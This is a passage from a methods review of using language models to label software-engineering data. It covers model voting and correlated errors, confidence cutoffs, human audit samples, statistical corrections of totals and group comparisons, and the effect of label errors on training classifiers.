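| How the models voted | Commits | Winning label matched the person's |
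|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 521 | 86.0% |
| Two against one | 94 | 54.3% |
| All three differed | 3 | No winner |

The best single model and the majority vote each had a kappa of 0.71 with the human labeller. Giving more weight to the better models did not help. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each model's error rates only from how the models agree with one another, reached 0.72.

Disagreement among the models identified difficult commits, since a two-to-one vote matched the person's label only about half the time. However, the models were unanimous on 73 of the 119 commits where the vote did not match the person's label. Sending the 97 commits on which the models disagreed to a person would have raised the match from about 81% to 88% at most. Some of the 73 may be the person's mistakes, because a second person who labelled 100 of the commits agreed with the first on only 76.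 But even on those 76, each model gave a different label 13% to 16% of the time.

Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when labelling optimisation techniques for *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* In a pilot, two models labelled each of 407 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review), and people settled the disagreements. The team then checked a random tenth of the labels the models had agreed on and found that about 10% were wrong. This estimate is rough because the check covered at most 41 pull requests.

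For the full study of 2,260 pull requests, the team replaced the human decisions with a third model and kept any label that at least two models chose. All three models agreed on 1,238 pull requests and two agreed on another 845. The team excluded the remaining 177. Using a third model made the work practical, but it doesn't address the errors in the pilot, because two models that make the same mistake can still outvote the third. More votes also wouldn't have fixed the main problems in the 20 disagreements that the team read, where about half involved changes that fitted several categories and another quarter involved optimisations that the categories covered poorly.

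One industrial result looks better but is hard to assess. A five-minute talk on the programme of the 2026 Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR) covers a pipeline for labelling Kotlin and Android code. It selects candidates from more than 75,000 company commits, then several models with over 20 billion parameters each label them by consensus. The abstract reports "86.84% unanimous agreement" between the models' consensus and senior experts.

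Only the abstract is public. It does not name the models or the categories, or give the number of items the experts checked or the share on which the models reached no consensus. A figure of 86.84% could come from as few as 38 items (33 matches), in which case the true rate could plausibly be between 73% and 94%. The abstract also states that models need at least 20 billion parameters for this kind of work, but it does not give the comparison behind that claim.

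### Measuring shared errors

A project can measure shared errors on any set of items with reference labels by counting the items that both models in each pair got wrong. If two models each make 30 errors on 200 items, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 30 × 30 / 200 = 4.5 items. In the example where three models fail together on 10% of items, each pair would share about 21 errors.

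The phi coefficient expresses this on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. For two models with the same error rate *e*, it is:

phi = (share of items both get wrong − *e*²) / (*e* × (1 − *e*)) = (0.103 − 0.0225) / 0.1275 ≈ 0.63

The average phi across all pairs then gives a rough number of independent votes that *k* models are worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average phi) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.63) ≈ 1.3

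In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models that decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The average phi was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best model. The predicted figure was 94% if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. About 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the number of effective votes.

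These were not software labels, but Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern on commits. Voting can still help. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, a majority vote across models raised agreement with individual people. A vote can beat a typical model without beating the best one, and finding the best one requires reference labels. A project with very few reference labels can use a vote to reduce the risk of relying on a poor model.

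Choosing models from different companies is a weak safeguard against shared errors. In Kohli's study, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for the company. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. When there are more than two possible labels, it is worth counting how often two models give the same wrong label, because a wrong label can win a majority only if several models choose it.

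The reference labels need checking too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on about 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When every model contradicts a reference label, someone should reread the item before counting the models' answer as a shared error.

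### Setting a confidence cutoff

The same items can show which labels are safe to accept without review. The project sorts them by the model's confidence and calculates the accuracy above each possible cutoff. Suppose it needs 90% accuracy and has 300 items with reference labels:

| Accept labels with confidence of at least | Labels accepted | Right | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
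| 0.95 | 120 | 116 | 96.7% (92% to 99%) |
| 0.90 | 180 | 167 | 92.8% (88% to 96%) |
| 0.80 | 240 | 213 | 88.8% (84% to 92%) |
| No cutoff | 300 | 255 | 85.0% (81% to 89%) |

A cutoff of 0.90 appears to meet the target, but the true accuracy could be as low as 88%. Lowering the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 60 labels, of which only 51 (85%) are right. The careful choice is 0.95, which leaves 60% of the items to people. The project should then confirm the accuracy on new items.

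On the software tasks that Ahmed and colleagues studied, replacing human ratings with GPT-4's where it was most confident generally preserved agreement better than replacing the same number at random. But a confidence cutoff that works for one model may be useless for another. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared human and model labels for teaching-related content. GPT-4o never reported confidence above 0.9 in that study, so accepting only labels above that level would have sent every item to people. Gemini Flash gave 91% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.7, and below 0.9 its confidence did almost nothing to predict whether people would agree. Claude Opus's confidence was a much better predictor, and agreement was 54 points higher on its high-confidence labels than on its low-confidence ones.

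### Giving the model only some of the questions

A project can also use the type of label to decide which items to send to people. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) studied 265 pull requests in which developers had shared their ChatGPT conversations. They scored the prompts from 0 to 2 on context (the code and errors supplied), specificity (how precisely the prompt described the task) and verification (whether it gave a way to check the answer). Two people scored 80 of the prompts and agreed on final scores, which the researchers compared with ChatGPT's.

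The next table shows weighted kappa, which treats near misses as smaller disagreements. Bold marks the combinations that the researchers assigned to the model.

| What happened to ChatGPT's code | Prompts | Context | Specificity | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers used it | 27 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Developers did not use it | 16 | 0.31 | 0.28 | **0.67** |
| ChatGPT produced no code | 24 | 0.62 | **0.44** | −0.08 |
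| The pull request closed without a merge | 13 | 0.54 | **0.58** | −0.02 |

People assigned all the context scores because the model's were 0.45 points too low on average. The three combinations given to the model cover 176 of the study's 795 scores, or 22%.

Reporting only the overall kappas (0.53 for context, 0.43 for specificity and 0.32 for verification) would have hidden most of this variation. But groups of 13 to 27 prompts are too small to support a firm rule for each combination. The human scores were also shaky. On specificity in the closed pull requests, where the model did well, the two people had a kappa of −0.57 before they discussed their scores.

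Choosing the labeller by outcome also creates a problem for the study's main analysis of how prompt scores relate to those outcomes. The researchers used the model's scores where ChatGPT had produced no code and people's scores where it had, then found a very strong link between specificity and getting code. Because the model's specificity scores were 0.2 points lower than people's on average, the change of labeller may explain part of that link. Using the same labeller for every group in a comparison avoids this problem.

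### How SynthCore chooses among candidates

Studies that combine several answers do not always use a vote. SynthCore, the method that Senthilkumar and Menzies introduced in March 2026, pools the results of separate few-shot sessions with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested it on 49 optimisation tasks, most of them from software engineering, such as choosing settings that give a system high throughput and low latency. It works as follows:

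1. Show the model a few configurations, sorted into better and worse ones, and ask it to invent a better one.
2. Find the real configuration in the dataset that is closest to the model's suggestion.
3. Repeat this in new sessions that have no access to earlier answers.
4. Rank all the candidates by their results on the task's goals and return the best.

The ranking uses the Chebyshev distance, a configuration's largest gap from the ideal on any goal, with each goal scaled from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. For example, a configuration that falls 0.1 short of ideal throughput and 0.3 short of ideal latency scores 0.3.

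Earlier work tried a single session per task. On tasks with many settings, that approach ranked among the top methods 53% of the time, while a standard statistical optimiser always did. SynthCore reached 71%, compared with 68% for the optimiser. This is a substantial improvement over single sessions, but the lead over the optimiser amounts to less than one task.

SynthCore's results do not show that voting improves labels, because SynthCore measures the suggested configurations and keeps the best one. If nineteen sessions produce a mediocre configuration and one produces an excellent one, a vote returns the mediocre one, while SynthCore returns the excellent one. The closest equivalent in programming is to generate several patches and keep one that passes the tests. No comparable measurement is available when models disagree about whether an issue is a bug.

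### When more models help

Extra models are most useful when they fail on different items, which a project can check with phi before adding them. They may also help if they examine different evidence. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) introduces SWE-Judge, which chooses among five ways of assessing code and combines the results. On average, its correlation with human scores was 5.9% to 183.8% higher than that of existing metrics, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining.

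Adding more models to a vote cannot fix incomplete instructions. In a pilot for *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), which checks statements about software architecture against the code, two model labellers had a kappa of only 0.39 because the instructions did not yet cover some cases, such as dependencies declared only in build files. A third model could have broken the ties, but people still had to decide how such cases should be labelled.

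People can disagree about the hard items too. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 14 of the judge's 22 false positives were on patches that human raters had disagreed about. One extra opinion may not settle whether such a patch is correct, so it needs either discussion among several people or a test that shows what the patch does.

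The other eight false positives were on patches the raters had not disputed, where one careful reader would probably have caught the mistake. Reviewing only the items on which models disagree will miss such errors when all the models make the same mistake. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the items on which every model agreed.

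## Checking model labels against a human sample and correcting the results

Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 commits and marked 1,200 of them, or 12%, as security fixes. The true share may be higher or lower, even if several models agree on the labels. People can label a random sample of the commits to estimate how often the model is wrong and in which direction, and to correct the 12% figure.

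### Drawing and labelling the sample

An audit measures the errors of one particular combination of model and instructions, so the order of the steps matters:

1. **Freeze the labeller.** Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings. Any later change creates a new labeller whose errors nobody has measured.
2. **Draw a random sample from the whole collection.** Leave out the items used to write or test the instructions. Someone revised the instructions until the model labelled those items correctly, so they would make it look too accurate.
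3. **Have at least two people label each sampled item independently.** They work from the same instructions and material as the model, without seeing its answers.
4. **Calculate agreement between the people** before they discuss anything.
5. **Settle their disagreements,** for example through a third person, with the model's answers still hidden. This gives the reference labels.
6. **Compare the model with the reference labels** and report the counts for each category.

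If the team rewrites the prompt because the result is poor, the sample becomes part of the pilot, and the team needs a fresh sample to check the new prompt.

Hiding the model's answers matters because accepting a plausible label is easier than thinking of a different one. This tendency probably helps explain the near-perfect human agreement in the study of security remarks.

The reliability of a human sample also depends on who labels it. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 24 language students labelled the kinds of evaluation expressed in TED talks. The students had a semester of training but no time for rounds of discussion, and their agreement was low. The models' labels were closer to an experienced linguist's than to the students'. An audit that used the students' labels as the reference would have counted some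 of the students' mistakes as model errors.

### The errors in 500 commits

Suppose the team samples 500 of the 10,000 commits, with these results:

| | People: security fix | People: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: security fix | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| Model: something else | 10 | 430 | 440 |
| Total | 47 | 453 | 500 |

The model and the people agree on 93.4% of the commits, but a labeller that never marked any commit as a security fix would agree with the people on 90.6%. Many researchers would accept the model's agreement rate and its kappa of about 0.66.

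Only 37 of the 60 commits in the sample that the model marked as security fixes are correct, a precision of 62%. It found 37 of the 47 real fixes, a recall of 79%. A dataset built from all 1,200 marked commits would therefore include roughly 460 that are not security fixes. The model's count of security fixes is too high because it raised 23 false alarms and missed only 10 fixes.

Both percentages are uncertain because they are based on few commits. The 95% confidence interval is 49% to 73% for precision and 65% to 88% for recall.

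### Sample size and rare classes

The number of sampled items in the category of interest matters more than the size of the whole sample. To estimate precision to within five percentage points, the team would need about 360 commits that the model marked, which would require a random sample of about 3,000 commits. Herzig and colleagues needed four minutes per inspection for issue reports. At that rate, two people each labelling the same 500 commits would take about 67 hours in total, and 3,000 commits would take 400 hours.

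Precision is easier to estimate than recall because the sample can be drawn from just the 1,200 commits the model marked as fixes. Estimating recall with the same accuracy requires about 260 real fixes, including ones the model missed, and nobody knows in advance which commits those are. A random sample would need about 2,700 commits to include that many.

A common compromise is to sample the marked commits more heavily and then weight the results. Suppose the team samples 150 of the 1,200 marked commits and 350 of the other 8,800. Each marked commit in the sample then represents 8 commits in the collection, and each of the others represents about 25. If people find 93 security fixes among the marked commits and 8 among the others, the estimated total is 93 × 8 + 8 × 25.1, or about 945 fixes. Without the weights, the estimated share of security fixes would be 20% of all commits, about twice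 the weighted estimate.

This design cuts the margin of error for precision from about 12 points to 8. But the estimate of how many fixes the model missed now depends on 8 commits, so the real number could plausibly be from about 90 to 390.

*ATLAS* (Lu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a software-engineering study that used such a design. Its system sorts 54,387 GitHub projects into a hierarchy of categories, and a language-model judge assessed how useful the hierarchy was. The judge decided whether one project could replace another in one test, and whether a project matched a search in a second test.

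People labelled 250 of these items, with extra sampling where disagreement was likely. After weighting the results back to the full set, the researchers reported kappas of 0.81 for the first test and 0.93 for the second. A second judge, from another company, agreed with the first at only 0.51 on replacements because it applied a stricter standard. Comparing the two judges alone could not have shown which standard was closer to people's.

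### Whether the model does as well as another person

Even if a model's precision is only 62%, another person might do no better. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues can check this by leaving out one human rater at a time. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three people label 100 commits, and the first person is left out. That person matches the other two better than the model does on 12 commits, the model matches them better on 8, and the remaining 80 are ties. The person is therefore ahead by four percentage points. A statistical test checks whether the person's true lead is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, which is allowed because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Against the first person, the model passes with a margin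 of 0.15 but not with 0.1. The test is repeated with each person left out in turn, and the model has to pass against at least half of them after a correction for running several tests.

The researchers tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. A model can pass without high accuracy. On a dataset that asked how two associated words are related, GPT-4o matched the majority label on only 38% of the items but still passed, because the people agreed with each other only 33% of the time. On another, it matched the majority on 68% of comparisons between chatbot conversations and failed. Nearly all the models passed when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

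The basic test is unsuitable for rare categories. Suppose three experts all agree that 9 of 100 commits are security fixes, and a model labels every commit "something else". Each expert does better than the model on 9 commits and ties with it on 91. The model still passes, because the experts' lead of 0.09 is within the margin of 0.2 recommended for experts.

A similar problem arose when people rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources. They gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model to pass with a basic prompt was Mistral 7B, which also gave mostly top scores. Calderon and colleagues therefore propose giving the rarer labels more weight. The later test by Omar and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it compares Krippendorff's alpha. Replacing one expert's labels with the useless model's would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47, and the model would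 fail.

Some teams have only one expert, which is common in security work. Calderon and colleagues suggest having less expert people label the same items, then testing whether their labels or the model's are closer to the expert's. The result is informative only if those people are reasonably competent, since almost any model can beat careless labellers.

### Correcting the total

Even a model that does as well as a person can produce a biased count. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from epidemiology, corrects such a count using the model's recall and its false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of other commits that the model wrongly marks, here 23 of 453, or 5.1%. The marked commits consist of the real fixes the model found plus the false alarms, and solving for the real fixes gives:

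corrected share = (share marked − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.120 − 0.051) / (0.787 − 0.051) ≈ 0.094

The corrected share is 9.4%, or about 940 commits instead of 1,200.

The formula's one attraction is that the team can correct the count in a second project without a new audit if the model's recall and false-positive rate are the same there. But those rates often change between projects, and the formula can then give impossible results. If the model marked 4% of the commits in the second project, the formula would give a share of −1.5%, because the assumed false-positive rate is higher than 4%.

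Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a simpler correction, which statisticians have long used in surveys. It takes the model's average over the whole collection and adds the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample. With "security fix" counted as 1 and everything else as 0, the difference is +1 for each of the 10 missed fixes and −1 for each of the 23 false alarms:

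corrected share = 12% + (10 − 23) / 500 = 12% − 2.6% = 9.4%

This correction works however biased the model is, because the human-labelled sample measures the bias and the formula removes it. The sample must be random or weighted, and the human labels must be correct.

People found 47 fixes in the 500 sampled commits, which is also 9.4%. All three estimates agree because the model happened to mark 12% of both the sample and the whole collection. If it had marked 1,300 commits in the collection, the sample alone would still give 9.4%, but prediction-powered inference would give 10.4% and Rogan-Gladen 10.8%.

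The methods differ more in precision. The next table shows each method's standard error, which is the typical size of the error caused by random sampling.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 9.4% | 1.31 | 6.8% to 12.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.4% | 1.48 | 6.5% to 12.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.4% | 1.14 | 7.2% to 11.6% |
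| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 9.4% | 0.98 | 7.5% to 11.3% |

These figures apply if the 10,000 commits are the entire collection being studied. If the commits were a sample from a larger archive, the third standard error would rise to about 1.19.

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the model, because it magnifies the random errors in the estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. Prediction-powered inference does slightly better than using the human labels alone, making 500 of them as informative as about 650 would be without the model.

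The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the model's labels a weight between 0 (ignore them) and 1 (the plain method). The best weight here is about 0.59, which makes the estimate from the 500 human labels as precise as one from about 890 human labels alone. For a yes-or-no label, simple arithmetic gives the same estimate. In the sample, 62% of the commits the model marked are real fixes, which implies 740 fixes among all 1,200 marked commits. Of the sampled commits it did not mark, 10 in 440 are fixes, which implies 200 among the other 8,800. The estimated total is 940 fixes.

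### When the model saves more work

The model's labels save the most work when the model's disagreements with people are rare compared with the variation in the labels. In the commit example, the model and people disagree on 6.6% of commits, which is a lot for a category that covers only 9.4% of them. If half of all commits were security fixes and the disagreement rate were still 6.6%, even the plain method would make 500 human labels as informative as about 1,900.

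Poor labels can make the plain method worse than using the human sample alone. On the Chromium bug reports, for example, about nine in ten of Gemini 2.5 Flash's security labels were false alarms. With its error rates there, the plain method would give an interval about 2.7 times as wide as the human sample alone. The tuned version would give an interval only about 3% narrower than the human sample alone. Theory and experiments in *PPI++* suggest that tuning is essentially never worse than either the human sample alone or the plain method, so there is little reason to prefer the plain method.

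Many software studies already have the data needed for such a correction. The study of review bots, for example, had human labels for a random sample of its comments. The correction would take a few lines of arithmetic for each category.

### Comparisons between groups

Studies often compare groups, which requires an accurate total for each group as well as overall. Suppose half of the 10,000 commits came from AI agents and half from people, and 9.4% of each half are security fixes. Agents may mention security more often in their commit messages, so suppose the model wrongly labels 8% of the agents' other commits as security fixes, but only 2% of the people's. With a recall of 79% in both halves, it would label about 15% of the agents' commits and about 9% of the people's as security fixes. A statistical test would find this difference highly significant, even though the true rates are equal.

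The overall precision, recall and kappa would be about the same as before. The problem appears only when the audit results are split by group. In a sample of 250 commits from each group, the model would wrongly flag about 18 commits by agents and 5 by people.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method for this called design-based supervised learning. It works as follows:

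1. Choose the items for human labelling with known probabilities. These can be higher for some items than others, but never zero.
2. Using the human-labelled items, train a simple model to predict the human label from the language model's label and anything else known about the item. Each item's prediction comes from a model trained without that item.
3. Replace every label with a corrected value. For an item without a human label, this is the prediction. For an item with one, it is the prediction plus the prediction's error divided by the item's probability of selection.
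4. Run the planned analysis, such as a regression, on the corrected values.

In the commit example, every commit had a 5% chance of selection, so step 3 multiplies the errors by 20. A marked commit gets a value of 0.62 if nobody checked it, 0.62 + 20 × 0.38 = 8.2 if people confirmed it, and 0.62 − 20 × 0.62 = −11.8 if they rejected it. These values mean nothing for an individual commit, but their averages are right, both overall and within each group. The method therefore only corrects statistics calculated from the labels and can't produce a cleaner dataset of security fixes.

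Egami and colleagues simulated labels that were 90% accurate and found that, without correction, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested real language-model labels on collections of about 500 texts, each with 100 human labels. On a misinformation task, the model was 78% accurate, but the share estimated from its labels alone was off by nine percentage points. The typical error was 4.3 points with the correction and 5.0 points with the human labels alone, so adding the model's labels improved precision about as much as adding 35 human labels would have. On a task where the model was 61% accurate, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so adding its labels hardly helped.

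The benefit was larger in a regression on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, run to find what kinds of legislators propose bills about the economy. In the version with equal numbers of economic and other bills, the typical error was 14% lower than with human labels alone. It was 31% lower when the prompt included five examples, which improved the language model's labels.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

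A team can choose from many reasonable models and prompts, and each combination makes different errors. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this choice changes a study's conclusion. It calls the resulting wrong conclusions "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended them.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets used in social science and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than another's. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

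Conclusions drawn from the model labels were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and showed the opposite difference 4% of the time.

Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses.

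The 31% figure gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference, so it is not the share of published findings that are wrong. Random labels would score about 52% on the same scale. A conclusion also counts as wrong when the two estimates are nearly the same but fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold. Error rates approached 70% near that threshold, but they remained substantial far from it. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are now old, and none of the tasks involved code. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but even a few mistakes can mislead if they fall mostly in one group, as in the example of agents' commits.

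The usual signs of good labels were weak evidence that the conclusions were correct. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% led to wrong conclusions half of the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct ones. That test measures whether the model resembles a person on individual items, which gives little information about whether its errors differ between the groups being compared.

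Baumann and colleagues also tried 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk of finding false differences. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the rate of false differences at 30% to 38%, while using 100 human labels and no model gave a rate of around 10%. Design-based supervised learning also lowered the rate substantially. Confidence-driven inference, a related method that selects items for human labelling where the model is likely to be wrong, lowered it to the intended 5% with 100 human labels.

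But the corrected analyses missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. This is largely because they account for uncertainty that the uncorrected mixture ignores. In the commit example, 250 human labels per group would detect a true difference of about seven points 80% of the time, and adding a model with modest accuracy doesn't make much smaller differences detectable. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. In some of the smaller datasets, 1,000 labels covered as much as 70% of the texts, so the same number may do less well in a large collection of commits.

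This seems to conflict with Egami and colleagues, who found that model labels improved on human labels alone. The difference is probably partly because they measured the size of the errors in the estimates, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance. Both studies support correcting the results rather than comparing groups with uncorrected model labels.

Fixing the model and prompt before looking at any results removes the easiest way to choose a convenient answer. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model and prompt in advance, reporting every combination tried, and repeating the analysis with other models and prompts. Readers should be told if the difference between agents and people disappears with a second reasonable prompt.

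### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections move the results towards the human labels, so any mistakes in those labels carry over into the results. Egami and colleagues acknowledge this about their method. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* goes further and argues that human labels should not automatically take precedence. When a model and a person disagree, either may be wrong, or the instructions may allow both answers.

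The usual response is adjudication, in which someone with more time or expertise re-examines the disputed items and decides the final label. Suppose an expert rereads the 33 commits on which the model and the people disagreed, and finds that 8 of the model's 23 supposed false alarms are security fixes the people overlooked, while 3 of its 10 supposed misses are not security fixes. The share of commits counted as security fixes then rises from 9.4% to 10.4%, the model's precision from 62% to 75%, and its recall from 79% to 87%.

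That procedure is biased towards the model, though. The expert rereads only items where the model and the people differ, so every label that changes becomes a match with the model. Mistakes they share go unnoticed. If 2% of the 430 commits that both had labelled as not being security fixes were in fact fixes, there would be about 9 more. The true share would then be 12.2%, close to the model's original figure, and the model's recall would be only 74%.

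It is fairer to settle disagreements between the human labellers before anyone sees the model's labels. If the team also wants an expert to reread the items on which the model differs, it can mix in a random sample of items on which everyone agreed and hide all the earlier labels. Weighting the results then corrects for the extra attention to disputed items. The same approach works when people are sent the texts on which several models disagree, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes.

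When rereading doesn't settle a label, more evidence can help. For vulnerability labels, running the old and new versions of the code has settled cases where two careful readers might disagree. If the adjudicators keep disagreeing because the instructions don't cover a case, the team needs a new rule, and both the model and the people have to apply it to the whole collection before a new audit.

Some items will remain ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range for these instead of forcing a single answer, and uses disagreement between models to estimate how many items are ambiguous. If human labellers find that 41 of the 500 commits are clearly security fixes and 12 could reasonably be labelled either way, the share in the sample lies between 8.2% and 10.6%, depending on how one defines a security fix, and a larger sample would not narrow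 that range.

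## Training on model labels and the effect of their errors

Correcting a total doesn't correct the individual labels, so a model trained on them still learns from the wrong ones. The effect depends partly on the kind of error. A classifier is trained on many examples of each category, so a few scattered mistakes may have little effect. But if the labeller consistently labels one category as another, the classifier can learn to do the same.

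### Random errors and confusions between categories

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared these two kinds of error. They trained Laya, a 395-million-parameter classifier that picks an answer from a list, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the 2,818 training messages, each to fit a given answer. It then labelled every message without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only messages whose label matched that answer.

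The researchers replaced some training labels with wrong ones and tested the classifier on 1,065 other messages with unaltered labels. Random errors could be any of the other labels. Confusion errors always used the wrong label that earlier versions of the classifier had rated most likely, so a mislabelled login question, for example, was always labelled as a password question. The table also includes a much simpler classifier that counts words and letter sequences.

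| Wrong training labels | Laya's accuracy | Change, in points | Accuracy of the simpler classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | | 85.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 | 82.8% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 | 79.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 | 66.4% |
| 20%, confusions | 79.4% | −7.4 | 75.8% |

(The changes come from unrounded accuracies.)

Random errors do less harm than consistent ones because they don't form a pattern that the classifier can learn. Suppose there are twelve topics and 20 of 100 login questions have wrong labels. If the errors are scattered over the other eleven topics, each of those topics receives about two of the questions, while 80 keep the right label. If all 20 are labelled "password", that label appears a quarter as often as the right one, on messages that already resemble password questions.

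Even random errors do more harm than removing the same number of rows would. With 20% of the labels wrong, 2,270 were still correct. Laya scored 87.0% after training on only 2,108 clean rows, so finding and deleting the wrong labels would probably have recovered all the lost accuracy. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set was as useful as about 1,100 clean rows with 20% random errors and about 455 with 20% confusions. Errors also lower accuracy more when the training set is smaller. With 1,413 rows, 20% random errors lowered it by 5.6 points.

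Model labellers' mistakes often look more like confusions than random errors. The models that labelled commits, for instance, often mixed up "build" and "chore". In the ticket study, a model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. On questions with a list of answers, it chose the same wrong answer that the confusion experiment used in 16 of its 33 disagreements (48%), compared with about 27% expected by chance. A stricter count gives 11 of 33 (33%), only slightly above chance. If the training labels had the same error rate, the researchers estimate that random errors would lower the score by 0.1 points and confusions by 1.3.

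These results are only a rough guide. Each error setting had a single training run, and the 95% interval for 10% random errors runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. All the messages were synthetic, and the test messages came from the same generator as the training messages. The researchers also used the test messages to work out which answers were easily confused, which may exaggerate the harm from confusions.

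The damage was visible because the test labels did not contain the added errors. If the same model labels both the training and test data, a team may see little or no loss, because predictions that repeat the labeller's mistakes count as correct. Similarly, the vulnerability detectors scored higher on the original labels than on the corrected ones.

Wrong labels also changed the classifier's confidence. Its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, but 12.3 points below with 20% random errors. A confidence cutoff chosen for one version of a classifier may therefore send far too many items for human review after retraining on noisier labels.

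### Smaller training sets and commits

Random errors in ten per cent of labels can be harmful. Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025), in *MANTRA*, added such errors to 700 commits hand-labelled by purpose, with seven categories such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They trained five models and tested them on 88 commits with clean labels. They also tried a method for dropping suspect commits during training. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent.

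| Model | No added errors | 10% wrong | 15% wrong | 15% wrong, suspect commits dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 69.4 | 49.5 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| CodeT5+ | 68.2 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 67.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.8 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 68.5 | 62.4 | 58.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 58.7 | 51.3 | 44.8 | 52.3 |

All five models lost at least six points with 10% wrong labels. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 88 test commits, and CodeBERT scored lower with 10% errors than with 15%, but every model's score fell. The small training set and Laya's earlier training on similar decisions probably explain much of the difference from the ticket study. Laya scored 69.4% before seeing any of the new data.

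The method for dropping commits uses the training loss, which measures how far a model's prediction is from the label. A model first learns patterns that most of the examples share, so the loss on wrongly labelled examples tends to stay high. After five passes through the commits, the method separates the high-loss examples from the rest and drops those that look persistently wrong. With 15% label errors, this raised the average F1 from 56 to 62, compared with 67 for ordinary training without added errors.

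The researchers tested this only with random errors. It would probably work less well when the labeller regularly confuses certain categories, because the model can learn the pattern in the wrong labels, and the loss on those examples then falls as well. An audit sample that shows which categories the labeller confuses protects better against such errors.

### Preferences from a judge

*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of using a judge's labels as training feedback. Its dataset is built from 10,000 programming instructions, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 14. GPT-3.5 was given the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities: following the instruction, explanation, efficiency, readability or style.

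The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each instruction. They kept 500 instructions for testing and used pairs from the other 9,500 to train CodeLlama 7B by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on about 100,000 other instructions with answers by GPT-4, and a combination of the two methods.

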